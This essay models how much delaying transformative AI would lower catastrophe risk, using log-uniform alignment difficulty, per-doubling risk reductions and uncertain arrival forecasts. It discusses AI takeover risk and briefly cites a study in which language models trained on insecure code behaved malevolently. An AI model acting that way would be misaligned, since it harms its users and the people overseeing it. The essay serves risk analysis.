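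Suppose two people agree that a delay would raise the chance of a solution by 13 percentage points. The first thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent if researchers fail and 5 percent if they succeed, so for that person the delay lowers the risk by about 11 points. The second agrees on the 5 percent but thinks developers would usually avoid catastrophe even without a solution, and so puts the chance of catastrophe if researchers fail at only 30 percent. On that view, the same delay lowers the risk by about 3 points.

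### A problem of unknown difficulty

The simplest model assumes that researchers solve alignment once their cumulative effort reaches a difficulty threshold, D, and that partial progress doesn't help before then. If we knew that D was 50,000 research-years, we could easily value a three-year delay. If the delay raised the total from 20,000 research-years to 44,000, it wouldn't help, because the total would still be below D. If it raised the total from 30,000 to 66,000, researchers would solve the problem in time.

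Nobody knows D even roughly. In a series of essays on setting research priorities, Owen Cotton-Barratt made this kind of ignorance the starting point. Someone who can't tell whether a problem will take ten thousand research-years, a hundred thousand or a million has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another, and so should give each the same probability. Going from 10,000 research-years to 20,000 then has the same chance of crossing the threshold as going from one million to two million. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of a solution by the time cumulative effort reaches C is

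P(D ≤ C) = ln(C/x) / ln(y/x)

Every doubling of effort adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to that chance. After C research-years, one more adds about 1/(C · ln(y/x)), so a research-year adds a hundredth as much after a million research-years as after 10,000.

In a field that grows exponentially, the growth makes up for these diminishing returns. A delay of d years multiplies C by e^(gd), and taking the logarithm leaves

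increase in the chance of success = g · d / ln(y/x)

The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the length of the delay, as long as C stays between x and y. This matches the guess in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

The size of the increase depends on x and y, which the forecaster has to choose because equal probabilities for an unlimited number of orders of magnitude would add up to more than one. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is impossible, every increase is multiplied by 0.8.

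### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a well-known diagram of how hard alignment might be, with five marks on its scale: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum estimated how much work the middle three marks represent and compared those amounts with the alignment work done so far.

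| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry through the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, work so far | last 55 years | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| P versus NP, guessed total | | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, work so far | last 25 years | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The post's underlying estimates are rough calculations by Claude and ChatGPT, and some are inconsistent. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, about two thirds of the estimated work on steam engine safety. But the note beside that entry lists 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Routine inspection also isn't research under the OECD's rule, and without it the steam engine total falls to between 5,000 and 10,000 person-years.

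The rocketry figure is broader because it includes all the engineering, not only the part that kept astronauts alive. About 97 percent of it comes from NASA's work between 1958 and 1972, and about 3 percent had been done by 1957.

The models' alignment estimates started from McAleese's headcounts and added people his lists had missed. One ChatGPT estimate was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years, and another was 12,000 to 26,000. The post added a little for research into how neural networks learn, then kept the lowest and highest figures from all the attempts. The low end is easier to defend, because a technical field that grew by 21 percent a year to reach McAleese's 604 people would have done about 3,200 person-years of work. The high end is more than eight times that amount.

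The post then describes where each of the older problems stood after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics but still had 75 to 88 percent of the work to do. By 27,000 person-years, they had finished or nearly finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in 1945, when V-2 rockets were falling on London, and 27,000 in about 1954, when most informed people would have thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

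The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at a comparable stage but more advanced than rocketry was, so it is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than rocketry. One argument that alignment is not as hard as the Apollo program is that stock market investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI. This is weak evidence about alignment, since investors can profit for years from products that are only well behaved enough to sell.

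P versus NP would rank beside steam engine safety if effort were the only measure. It ranks above Apollo on Olah's scale because it may need a new idea that few people are able to look for, and a government can't get such an idea by hiring 400,000 engineers.

The post's best-known number is its guess that alignment is 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent excluding laborious, detailed work that AI could take over. Its author calls this a gut feeling but is "rather certain" that the figure is below 40 percent. At 20 percent annual growth, five more years would multiply the total work done by 2.5, raising 10 percent to 25 and 20 percent to 50. The author concludes that five years is probably too short and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast and gain more time if it can. The faster growth alone would still bring it only to 40 or 80 percent.

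That projection assumes a known threshold, D. If 10,000 research-years are 10 percent of the work needed, D is 100,000. At 20 percent annual growth, the field would take 12.6 years to reach D, so moving arrival from five years away to eight would raise "percent done" from 25 to 43 and still leave the problem unsolved. The post's estimates are also too imprecise to determine D. Its ranges for the work done and the percentage done imply a threshold anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 research-years.

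### What three more years add

The historical comparisons can supply the limits x and y. Let the range start at 10,000 research-years, the middle of the post's estimate for alignment so far, since that much work has not been enough. Let it end at 3.5 million, the size of rocketry through Apollo. The top is 350 times the bottom, or 8.5 doublings, so each doubling adds 11.8 percentage points to the chance of success. A three-year delay at 30 percent growth gives 1.14 doublings:

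3 · ln 1.3 / ln 350 = 0.134

If transformative AI were five years away, the field would have done 37,000 research-years by the time it arrived and would have a 22 percent chance of having solved alignment. If it were eight years away, the chance would be 36 percent. For the person who put u at 90 percent and v at 5 percent, the three extra years would lower the probability of catastrophe from 71 percent to 60 percent.

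Growth of 20 percent a year would reduce the gain from 13 points to 9, and growth of 40 percent would increase it to 17. Crowding matters about as much. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, useful work doubles half as many times, and the gain is about 7 points if the threshold for useful work still spans a 350-fold range.

A 350-fold range may also be too narrow for someone who has no idea how hard alignment is, because it implies a 39 percent chance that the threshold lies within a single tenfold interval, such as 50,000 to 500,000 research-years. Limiting that chance to 30 percent would require a range of about 2,200-fold, and the three-year delay would then add 10 percentage points.

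Spreading the probability evenly is an assumption, and many people would think the middle of the range more likely than the ends. Their view gives a bell curve over the logarithm of difficulty. The table compares three probability distributions for the threshold, all with a median of 187,000 research-years. The bell curve has 90 percent of its probability between 10,000 and 3.5 million research-years. The last three columns show how many percentage points a three-year delay adds to the chance of success.

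| Research-years at the earlier date | Three years later | Known threshold | Even spread | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 88,000 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| 130,000 | 286,000 | 100 | 13 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,200,000 | 0 | 13 | 9 |

On a bell curve, a delay has the largest effect when it carries the field through the middle. A field at 10,000 research-years is still in the left tail, so the first three years of delay add 6 points and the next three add 11. Someone who holds this view and thinks the field has barely started should value a long delay more than twice as much as one half as long.

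Failure is also evidence about D. If the field reached 100,000 research-years without a solution, the even spread would have only a 35-fold range left, and each further doubling would add 19 percentage points instead of 12. Failure oddly makes the next doubling look more promising because the upper limit is fixed. Someone who had seen 100,000 research-years produce no solution would probably raise that limit.

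The threshold might rise over time. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that more sophisticated systems are plausibly harder to align. It places GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 on its scale of what alignment requires, and describes a hypothetical successor that needs level 5. If later AI is harder to align, effort has to grow faster than the threshold for delay to help. At 30 percent growth under the even spread, each year of delay adds 4.5 points if the threshold is fixed, but only 1.5 if it doubles every four years.

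### Many problems instead of one

Alignment may be more like a field of many problems than a single problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that such a field also tends to give logarithmic returns. Suppose it has about equal numbers of problems that take ten, a hundred and a thousand research-years, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones. Solving each group then takes ten times as much research as solving the previous one, for roughly the same benefit. Progress is therefore steady if resources grow exponentially.

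Returns to research do look logarithmic in some fields. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly level while spending on research has grown exponentially. In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic.

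The order in which researchers take the problems doesn't matter very much. Cotton-Barratt tried the extreme case in which researchers know nothing about the problems' difficulty and split their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. In a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the value of an extra unit of work fell by a factor of 1.4 as total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000. Under logarithmic returns, it would have fallen by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

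The rule is weakest at the beginning and end of a field's development, and alignment is a young field. According to Cotton-Barratt, Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of leading contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If progress in alignment follows the square root of total effort, and that effort grows 30 percent a year, then progress speeds up over time and a three-year delay increases total progress by 48 percent, whenever the delay occurs. However, the number of leading contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

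It is also hard to estimate how much solving more problems lowers the risk. A new drug helps some patients even if chemists never find another, but an AI system might need all of its dangerous faults fixed before it is safe. Suppose there are ten such faults, and researchers have the same independent chance of fixing each. Raising that chance from 50 to 55 percent leaves the chance of fixing all ten below 0.3 percent, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent increases the chance of fixing all ten from 35 to 60 percent. Steady progress on each fault would then reduce the risk very little for a long time and a great deal near the end.

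Healthy life expectancy provides a measure of progress in medical research. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, it rises by six months a decade while investment in medical research grows by 3 percent a year, so each 3 percent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. Alignment researchers have no equivalent measure for estimating what past doublings of resources achieved.

### A fixed cut for every doubling

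A cruder rule assigns a reduction in risk to each doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted research effort, without defining what counts as a solution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed it, using a relative cut of 5 to 10 percent per doubling as an example. The commenter was responding to an estimate of how much good one extra alignment researcher would do, which gave the whole field a 10 percent chance of averting disaster and divided this by the number of researchers. The commenter objected that 500 people surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have.

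If ρ is the relative cut and n the number of doublings, the new risk is

P_new = P_old · (1 − ρ)^n

Suppose each doubling of total alignment research removes a fraction ρ of the remaining risk of catastrophe. With 1.14 doublings, a 30 percent risk falls to 28.3 percent if ρ is 5 percent and to 26.6 percent if ρ is 10 percent. Halving the risk would take 13.5 doublings in the first case and 6.6 in the second, which is 36 or 17 years if research grows 30 percent a year.

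The commenter assumed these percentages, and nobody has measured them since. In 2026, a student built a calculator for careers in AI safety that used 5 percent as the default, and called that figure the input they were least confident about. The student wrote that this assumption almost entirely determines whether a field of about 1,100 people lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

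More research could even raise the risk. Readers of the student's post argued that past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. To allow for this, the student suggested assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. Under those assumptions, the three-year delay lowers a 30 percent risk to 27.3 percent instead of 26.6.

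Other response functions make a delay look far more valuable. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses numbers chosen "for the sake of example" to illustrate the transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk would be about 40 percent.

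*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) fits a model to two estimates of the risk of catastrophe, 75 percent and, under a safer regime, 40 percent. In the model, AI has some chance each month of causing a catastrophe, called the hazard. Safety research accumulates as a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Gan treats the safer regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and calculates how productive research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. Each month of research must cut all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so a year cuts it by 64 percent.

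Under the rule of 5 to 10 percent per doubling, a one-year delay at 30 percent growth would lower a 75 percent risk only to 74 or 72 percent. Gan's result of 40 percent is much lower partly because the year of delay comes when AI systems are already doing much of the research. The 8.3 percent is not independent evidence that a year helps this much, because it is just the value needed to get 40 percent. Gan's equation would give 57 percent if research were half as productive, and 76 percent if it achieved nothing. That last figure is slightly higher than the risk without the pause because the existing AI would have been running for an extra year.

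Even on this generous curve, the risk takes years to get close to zero. If knowledge kept accumulating at the fitted rate, a two-year pause would leave an 18 percent risk, a three-year pause 8 percent and a five-year pause 3 percent. Members of the AI Futures Project have drawn similar conclusions without relying on Gan's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, expect their proposal to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

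### Whether anyone can know the curve

Another commenter in the forum discussion rejected the whole exercise. They thought it extraordinarily hard to determine how talent turns into results, and expected the true curve to have strange bends. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation of a hundred well-chosen people might succeed. A rule that assigns a small, equal improvement to each of the roughly seven doublings between one person and a hundred would not capture this.

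The objection is right about any particular curve. But someone who recommends a delay so that researchers can do more work already assumes that the curve slopes downwards, and someone who calls a one-year delay useless assumes that it is nearly flat. Writing the assumption down at least lets other people see how much the conclusion depends on it.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the curve also has some limits even when we know little about the problem. Its baseline is a 10 percent chance of success per doubling of resources, and at that rate a three-year delay would add 11 percentage points to the chance of success. A problem ten times less tractable would have only a 10 percent chance of being solved by a thousandfold increase in resources, and the essay argues that few problems worth considering are that intractable. Even for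 such a problem, the delay would add about one point.

The essay's exceptions to logarithmic returns matter for alignment. Some work has roughly linear returns, like clearing rubbish from a yard, where each extra load takes about the same effort to remove. Some problems have no solution, or nobody knows how to begin. Physicists don't work on teleportation, for example, because they have no plan of attack. A reader added that logarithmic returns are only a starting point for when you know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to get doses to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

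Gan tries to avoid relying on the exact curve by calculating how unproductive research could be before a safety promise becomes impossible to keep. In one example, a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year. The final system's hazard would start at 57 times that limit. If research is as productive as the fitted value and a company devotes all its computing power to safety, closing the gap would take about 17 months, and the schedule allows 30. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

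So a regulator could use a lower limit on productivity instead of an estimate. The regulator would still have to establish that limit because, as Gan points out, nobody could guarantee such a ceiling on the hazard if productivity could be arbitrarily low. The limit might come from a record of how much past alignment work has reduced dangerous behaviour in successive AI systems, provided the same methods kept working on stronger systems.

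People who think alignment is about as hard as P versus NP doubt that more research will do much to lower the probability of catastrophe. According to the Alignment Forum post, they believe that most current work will not help to control a superintelligence and may even create false confidence. They expect help to come from an abstract advance that only a few people are looking for, or that nobody has thought of yet. If they are right, most of the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years produced a broad exploration at best.

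The post's author finds this a little implausible. Aviation and nuclear power became safer by adding one precaution after another, and the author expects alignment to work the same way. They also point to recent successes. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave malevolently in general, and by June several teams had found the cause and a way to reverse it. But researchers could study and retrain these models at leisure. Such successes don't show whether the field is making progress towards advances that matter only for systems much smarter than their overseers.

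On the pessimistic view, a delay still gives the right few people more time, but growth in the field no longer adds to their work. Suppose 30 people have been looking for the missing idea for 20 years, a total of 600 research-years, and their number isn't growing. Three more years would add 90 research-years, an increase of 15 percent or a fifth of a doubling. If the threshold for their kind of work also lies somewhere in a 350-fold range, here starting at 600 research-years, the delay adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 13. Moving 30 suitable researchers from other alignment work into theirs would also add 90 research-years over those three years, and would take a twentieth of the people McAleese counted.

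## What uncertain arrival dates do to the estimate

The calculations so far have used a known arrival date. But someone who thinks AI could arrive next year or in 2050 has to give each possible date a probability, so the amount of research done before arrival is uncertain too.

### Averaging over arrival dates

The simplest assumption is that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, however long people have already waited. If h is that chance in continuous form, the probability that AI still hasn't arrived after T years is e^(−hT). By then, a field that has always grown at rate g will have done e^(gT) times as much research as it has today. The average of this multiple over all possible dates is

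∫ h · e^(−hT) · e^(gT) dT, from T = 0 to ∞, = h / (h − g)

as long as g is smaller than h.

Suppose h = 0.25, which means a 22 percent chance of arrival each year, and growth is 20 percent a year (g = 0.182). On average, the field will have done 3.7 times today's total when AI arrives. The median arrival date, ln 2 / h, is only 2.8 years away, and by then the total will be 1.7 times today's. The average is higher because late arrivals come with much larger totals. Dates more than ten years away have a combined chance of 8 percent but contribute half of the average. The chance that the total reaches the average before AI arrives is only about one in six.

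The gap widens quickly as growth speeds up. At 25 percent growth the average is 9.3 times today's total, and at 28 percent it is about 80 times. At 28.4 percent, g equals h and the average is infinite, because the research total grows as fast as the probability of each later date shrinks. At 30 percent growth, arrivals in the next 20 years contribute 5.7 to the average multiple. Arrivals between 20 and 40 years from now contribute another 7.3, although the chance of arrival in that period is less than 1 percent. No field can grow forever, so the true average is finite, but its size depends on when growth stops in scenarios that almost certainly won't happen.

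This makes average effort a bad guide to risk. Suppose that solving alignment takes exactly three times the research done so far. At 20 percent growth, researchers would need six years to do that much, and the chance that AI takes that long to arrive is only 22 percent. If catastrophe has a 90 percent chance when researchers fail and a 5 percent chance when they succeed, the risk is 71 percent. Someone who looked only at the average effort, 3.7 times the research done so far, would expect success and put the risk at 5 percent.

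To avoid this mistake, work out the risk for each date first and then average the risks:

P(catastrophe) = ∫ p(T) · P(catastrophe | arrival at T) dT

where p(T) is the probability density of arrival at time T.

The error is smaller with a gentler response function. Suppose that the risk would be 30 percent if AI arrived today and that each doubling of research removes 10 percent of whatever risk remains. Averaging the risk over all possible arrival dates gives 27.0 percent. Using the average amount of research gives 24.6 percent, which is too low, and the median date gives 27.8 percent. Under a rule like this, the average number of doublings is much more informative than the average amount of research. The average number of doublings equals g / (h · ln 2), about 1.05 in this example, and stays finite at any growth rate.

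Using average effort also undervalues research done now. With logarithmic returns, calculating from the average of 3.7 times makes an extra research-year worth 27 percent of what it would be if AI arrived today. Averaging its value over all arrival dates instead gives h / (h + g), or 58 percent, because AI is quite likely to arrive early, when the field is still small.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

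Real forecasts don't assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, and they changed quickly during 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

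The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the labour. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so the part that comes from researchers' ideas must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, speeding up ideas two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner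 at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that labour increased about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts of this kind greatly overestimate what AI can do on messy, real-world tasks. It cites data from OpenAI, where the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, the article uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so progress could be fast at Anthropic and slower at OpenAI.

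*Quickly, There's No Time* takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. But it says it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development down. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The main exception was AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

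If AI overtakes the top experts by the end of 2027, people will have done at most about 27 percent more alignment research by then than they have today, assuming 25 percent growth. The extrapolations in Lifland and colleagues' update put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, which would leave time for roughly 5 to 45 percent more. On these dates, growth in human research hardly matters, and most of the additional research would have to come from AI during the automation window.

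The same group's dates have also moved in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Then, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. At 25 percent annual growth, arrival three years earlier roughly halves the human research done before it.

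Toby Ord argued in early 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Many of the experts also have broad distributions themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median was 2038, and the 80 percent interval ran from three years to a hundred.

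The table converts these two forecasts into research done before arrival. It assumes that headcount grows 25 percent a year until it reaches 100 times today's level. Without that ceiling, a century of growth would multiply total research about five billion times. The last column gives the chance that researchers have solved alignment by arrival, if the difficulty threshold is evenly spread over a 350-fold range that starts at today's total.

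| Forecast from early 2026 | Years until arrival | Total research, compared with today | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early end | 1 | 1.2 times | 4% |
| Kokotajlo, median | 4 | 2.4 times | 15% |
| Kokotajlo, late end | 25 | 130 times | 83% |
| Ord, early end | 3 | 1.9 times | 11% |
| Ord, median | 12 | 14 times | 45% |
| Ord, late end | 100 | 1,800 times | 100% |

Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are eight years apart, but each person's own range is far wider. Someone who holds Ord's view should expect alignment to be almost certainly unsolved in some futures and almost certainly solved in others. The 100 percent figure arises partly because the assumed range has an upper limit and excludes the possibility that alignment is impossible.

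One reader of Ord's essay accepted the broad distribution of arrival dates but still thought most people should plan for early arrival. The reader put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at about 50 percent, and argued that work aimed at early dates has more effect because the problem is more neglected, the risk is higher and less will have changed by then. Ord agreed that the world as a whole should prepare more for early arrival, but suspected that people already working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 percent, so a book that needs five years to have an effect still keeps 80 percent of its expected value.

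### Published estimates of risk by date

Few people have published estimates of how the risk changes with the arrival date, and three of the four here date from 2022 or use data from that year. The arrival dates they assume are now badly out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how a leading forecast from 2020, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. By early 2026, most of the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The old estimates are still useful for how they relate risk to the arrival date.

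#### A race between alignment and catastrophe

The most elaborate of them is a simulation entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It adapts Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model, which multiplies together the probabilities of the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's model doesn't include when each step happens, so it can't represent researchers solving alignment just in time. The simulation models a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a solution to alignment. It runs thousands of times, with dates drawn at random from the author's 2022 survey of the AI risk community.

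The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for a solution to alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would put the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But when both dates are uncertain, the solution sometimes comes first. If the median date for a solution were five years after the median date for a catastrophe, and each date followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, the solution would come first in 41 percent of cases.

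When alignment and catastrophe could come in either order, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. (The essay calls this change an increase in one place, but its figures show a fall.) In some runs, a nuclear war or a totalitarian takeover came before the AI catastrophe, so not all of the fall is a gain in safety.

In the simulation, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. With the growth rate and ceiling used in the table, total research would double about nine times in those 46 years, so each doubling would remove about 7 percent of the remaining risk. That is within the 5 to 10 percent range suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the simulation uses only dates and does not model research effort, and its author did not know whether progress on alignment depends mainly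 on time, money or expertise.

#### A forecast for alignment itself

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. Very few had thought about when a solution might come, and those who gave a forecast said 2037. The organisers later turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. They compared it with forecasts for an early form of AGI on the website Metaculus and calculated a 59 percent chance that the solution would come first.

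They also took 24 researchers' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe, 28.7 percent, and lowered it according to the chance that a solution would already exist when AGI arrived. They assumed a solution would work 90 percent of the time. Their formula gives a risk of 24.6 percent if AGI arrives in 2027, 15.8 percent in 2037 and 7.0 percent in 2047.

This curve is probably too steep and too low. The 24 researchers had presumably already allowed for some chance that the field would solve alignment in time, so lowering their estimates for the same reason counts future research twice. A reader also objected that the exercise treats the dates of AGI and of a solution as independent. The organisers agreed that the two might interact in many ways and said the calculation was only an illustration.

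The objection applies to any comparison of two uncertain dates. Faster progress in AI gives alignment researchers more advanced systems to study, so if AGI arrives early, alignment may be solved early too. In the example with medians five years apart, a correlation of 0.8 between the two dates would lower the chance that alignment is solved first from 41 to 30 percent. Alignment has the later median date, so it comes first less often when an early solution tends to coincide with faster progress towards catastrophe.

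#### One forecaster's risk for each period

Also before 2025, a forecaster started a forum thread to collect estimates of risk by arrival date, having found no survey that asked for them. The forecaster gave these figures:

| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival in this period | Risk of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
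| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying each risk by the probability of its arrival dates and adding the results gives an overall risk of 50 percent, which matches the forecaster's starting guess. The forecaster's dates are far later than most current ones, with 63 percent of the probability after 2040, but the risk column can be combined with new dates. If AGI were certain to arrive before 2030, the overall risk would rise only to 60 percent.

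The midpoints of the second and third periods are seven and a half years apart. At 25 percent annual growth, total research would double 2.4 times between them, while the risk falls by five percentage points, or only about two points per doubling. Between the midpoints of the 2030–2040 and 2040–2060 periods, the risk falls by about one point per doubling.

The forecaster's reasons explain why the curve is so flat. Of the 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, 10 points came from worlds where alignment is fairly easy and extra time makes little difference. Another 20 came from worlds where researchers solve alignment mainly through hard technical work. A later arrival would help there, although it could also leave researchers less time with the powerful AI systems they most need to study. The remaining 20 came from worlds where governments and companies slow AI down, and the forecaster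 was unsure whether a later arrival would make such a slowdown more or less likely.

#### Three dates compared

Forethought thinks that AI takeover is probably less likely if AI fully automates AI research in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, but gives no probabilities. It does give two people's separate estimates of how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Both estimates are 30 to 50 percent higher for an arrival in 2035 than for one in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent higher for 2035 than for 2045. An early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control of the world's resources, while a late one makes it more likely that an authoritarian government will lead in AI.

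Under these estimates, lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The value of alignment research can therefore depend on the arrival date even if the research reduces the risk by the same amount. But Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 come out best.

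### A late arrival and a delayed one

The possible worlds in which advanced AI arrives on different dates differ in more than the date, so a forecaster's risk for each date doesn't measure what a delay would achieve. If someone gives a risk of 60 percent for arrival in 2028 and 40 percent for 2040, a 12-year delay would not necessarily remove 20 percentage points of risk.

If AI doesn't arrive until 2045, it was probably harder to build than people now expect. Progress would then probably also be slower after AI took over the research, which would give governments more warning and researchers more time to use AI that they could still control. Deliberately delaying an AI that is easy to build would not make it any harder to build, so progress after the delay could be as fast as it would have been without one.

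Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it arrives in 2028 and carries a 60 percent risk, and if it is hard, it arrives in 2040 and carries a 40 percent risk. Now suppose AI is easy to build but people delay it until 2040. At 25 percent annual growth, the extra 12 years bring 3.9 doublings of research. If each doubling removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, the delay lowers the risk from 60 to 49 percent. Comparing the two original cases therefore overstates the benefit of delay, because nine of the 20 points between them come from AI being hard to build.

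The comparison can also make a delay look less useful than it is. Forethought suggests that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which gives it a detailed understanding of human values before developers train it to act on them. AI that arrives in 2045 is more likely to come from a different method. Someone who expects that method to be more dangerous might give 2045 nearly the same risk as 2027, even if they believe two decades of research would help a great deal.

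For the same reason, the two points per doubling in the forum forecaster's figures combine the effect of research with everything else the forecaster expects to be different if AI arrives later, so they do not measure how much research helps. To estimate the value of a delay, a forecaster would have to say how dangerous the same AI would be if it came later, and none of the four attempts addresses this directly.

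### How much disagreement dates can explain

Suppose two people agree that the field grows by 25 percent a year and agree on how much each doubling of research reduces the risk, but one of them expects AI ten years later. Research doubles 3.2 times in those ten years. If the person with the earlier date puts the risk at 30 percent, the other should put it at about 25 percent when each doubling removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, or about 21 percent when it removes 10 percent. The ten-year disagreement therefore changes the risk estimate by only five to nine percentage points.

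Actual estimates are much further apart, ranging from 5 to 95 percent in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. To produce that gap, two people's arrival dates would have to be 87 years apart if each doubling removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, or 178 years apart if each doubling removes 5 percent.

People's estimates also differ widely when they all use the same deadline. The organisers of the London exercise collected several estimates of the risk before 2070. Nate Soares gave 77 percent, Neel Nanda 9 percent and David Wallace 2 percent. In 2022, 2070 was 48 years away. Even if Soares had expected AI immediately and Wallace had expected it in 2070, the 10 percent rule would have lowered Soares's estimate only to about 15 percent.

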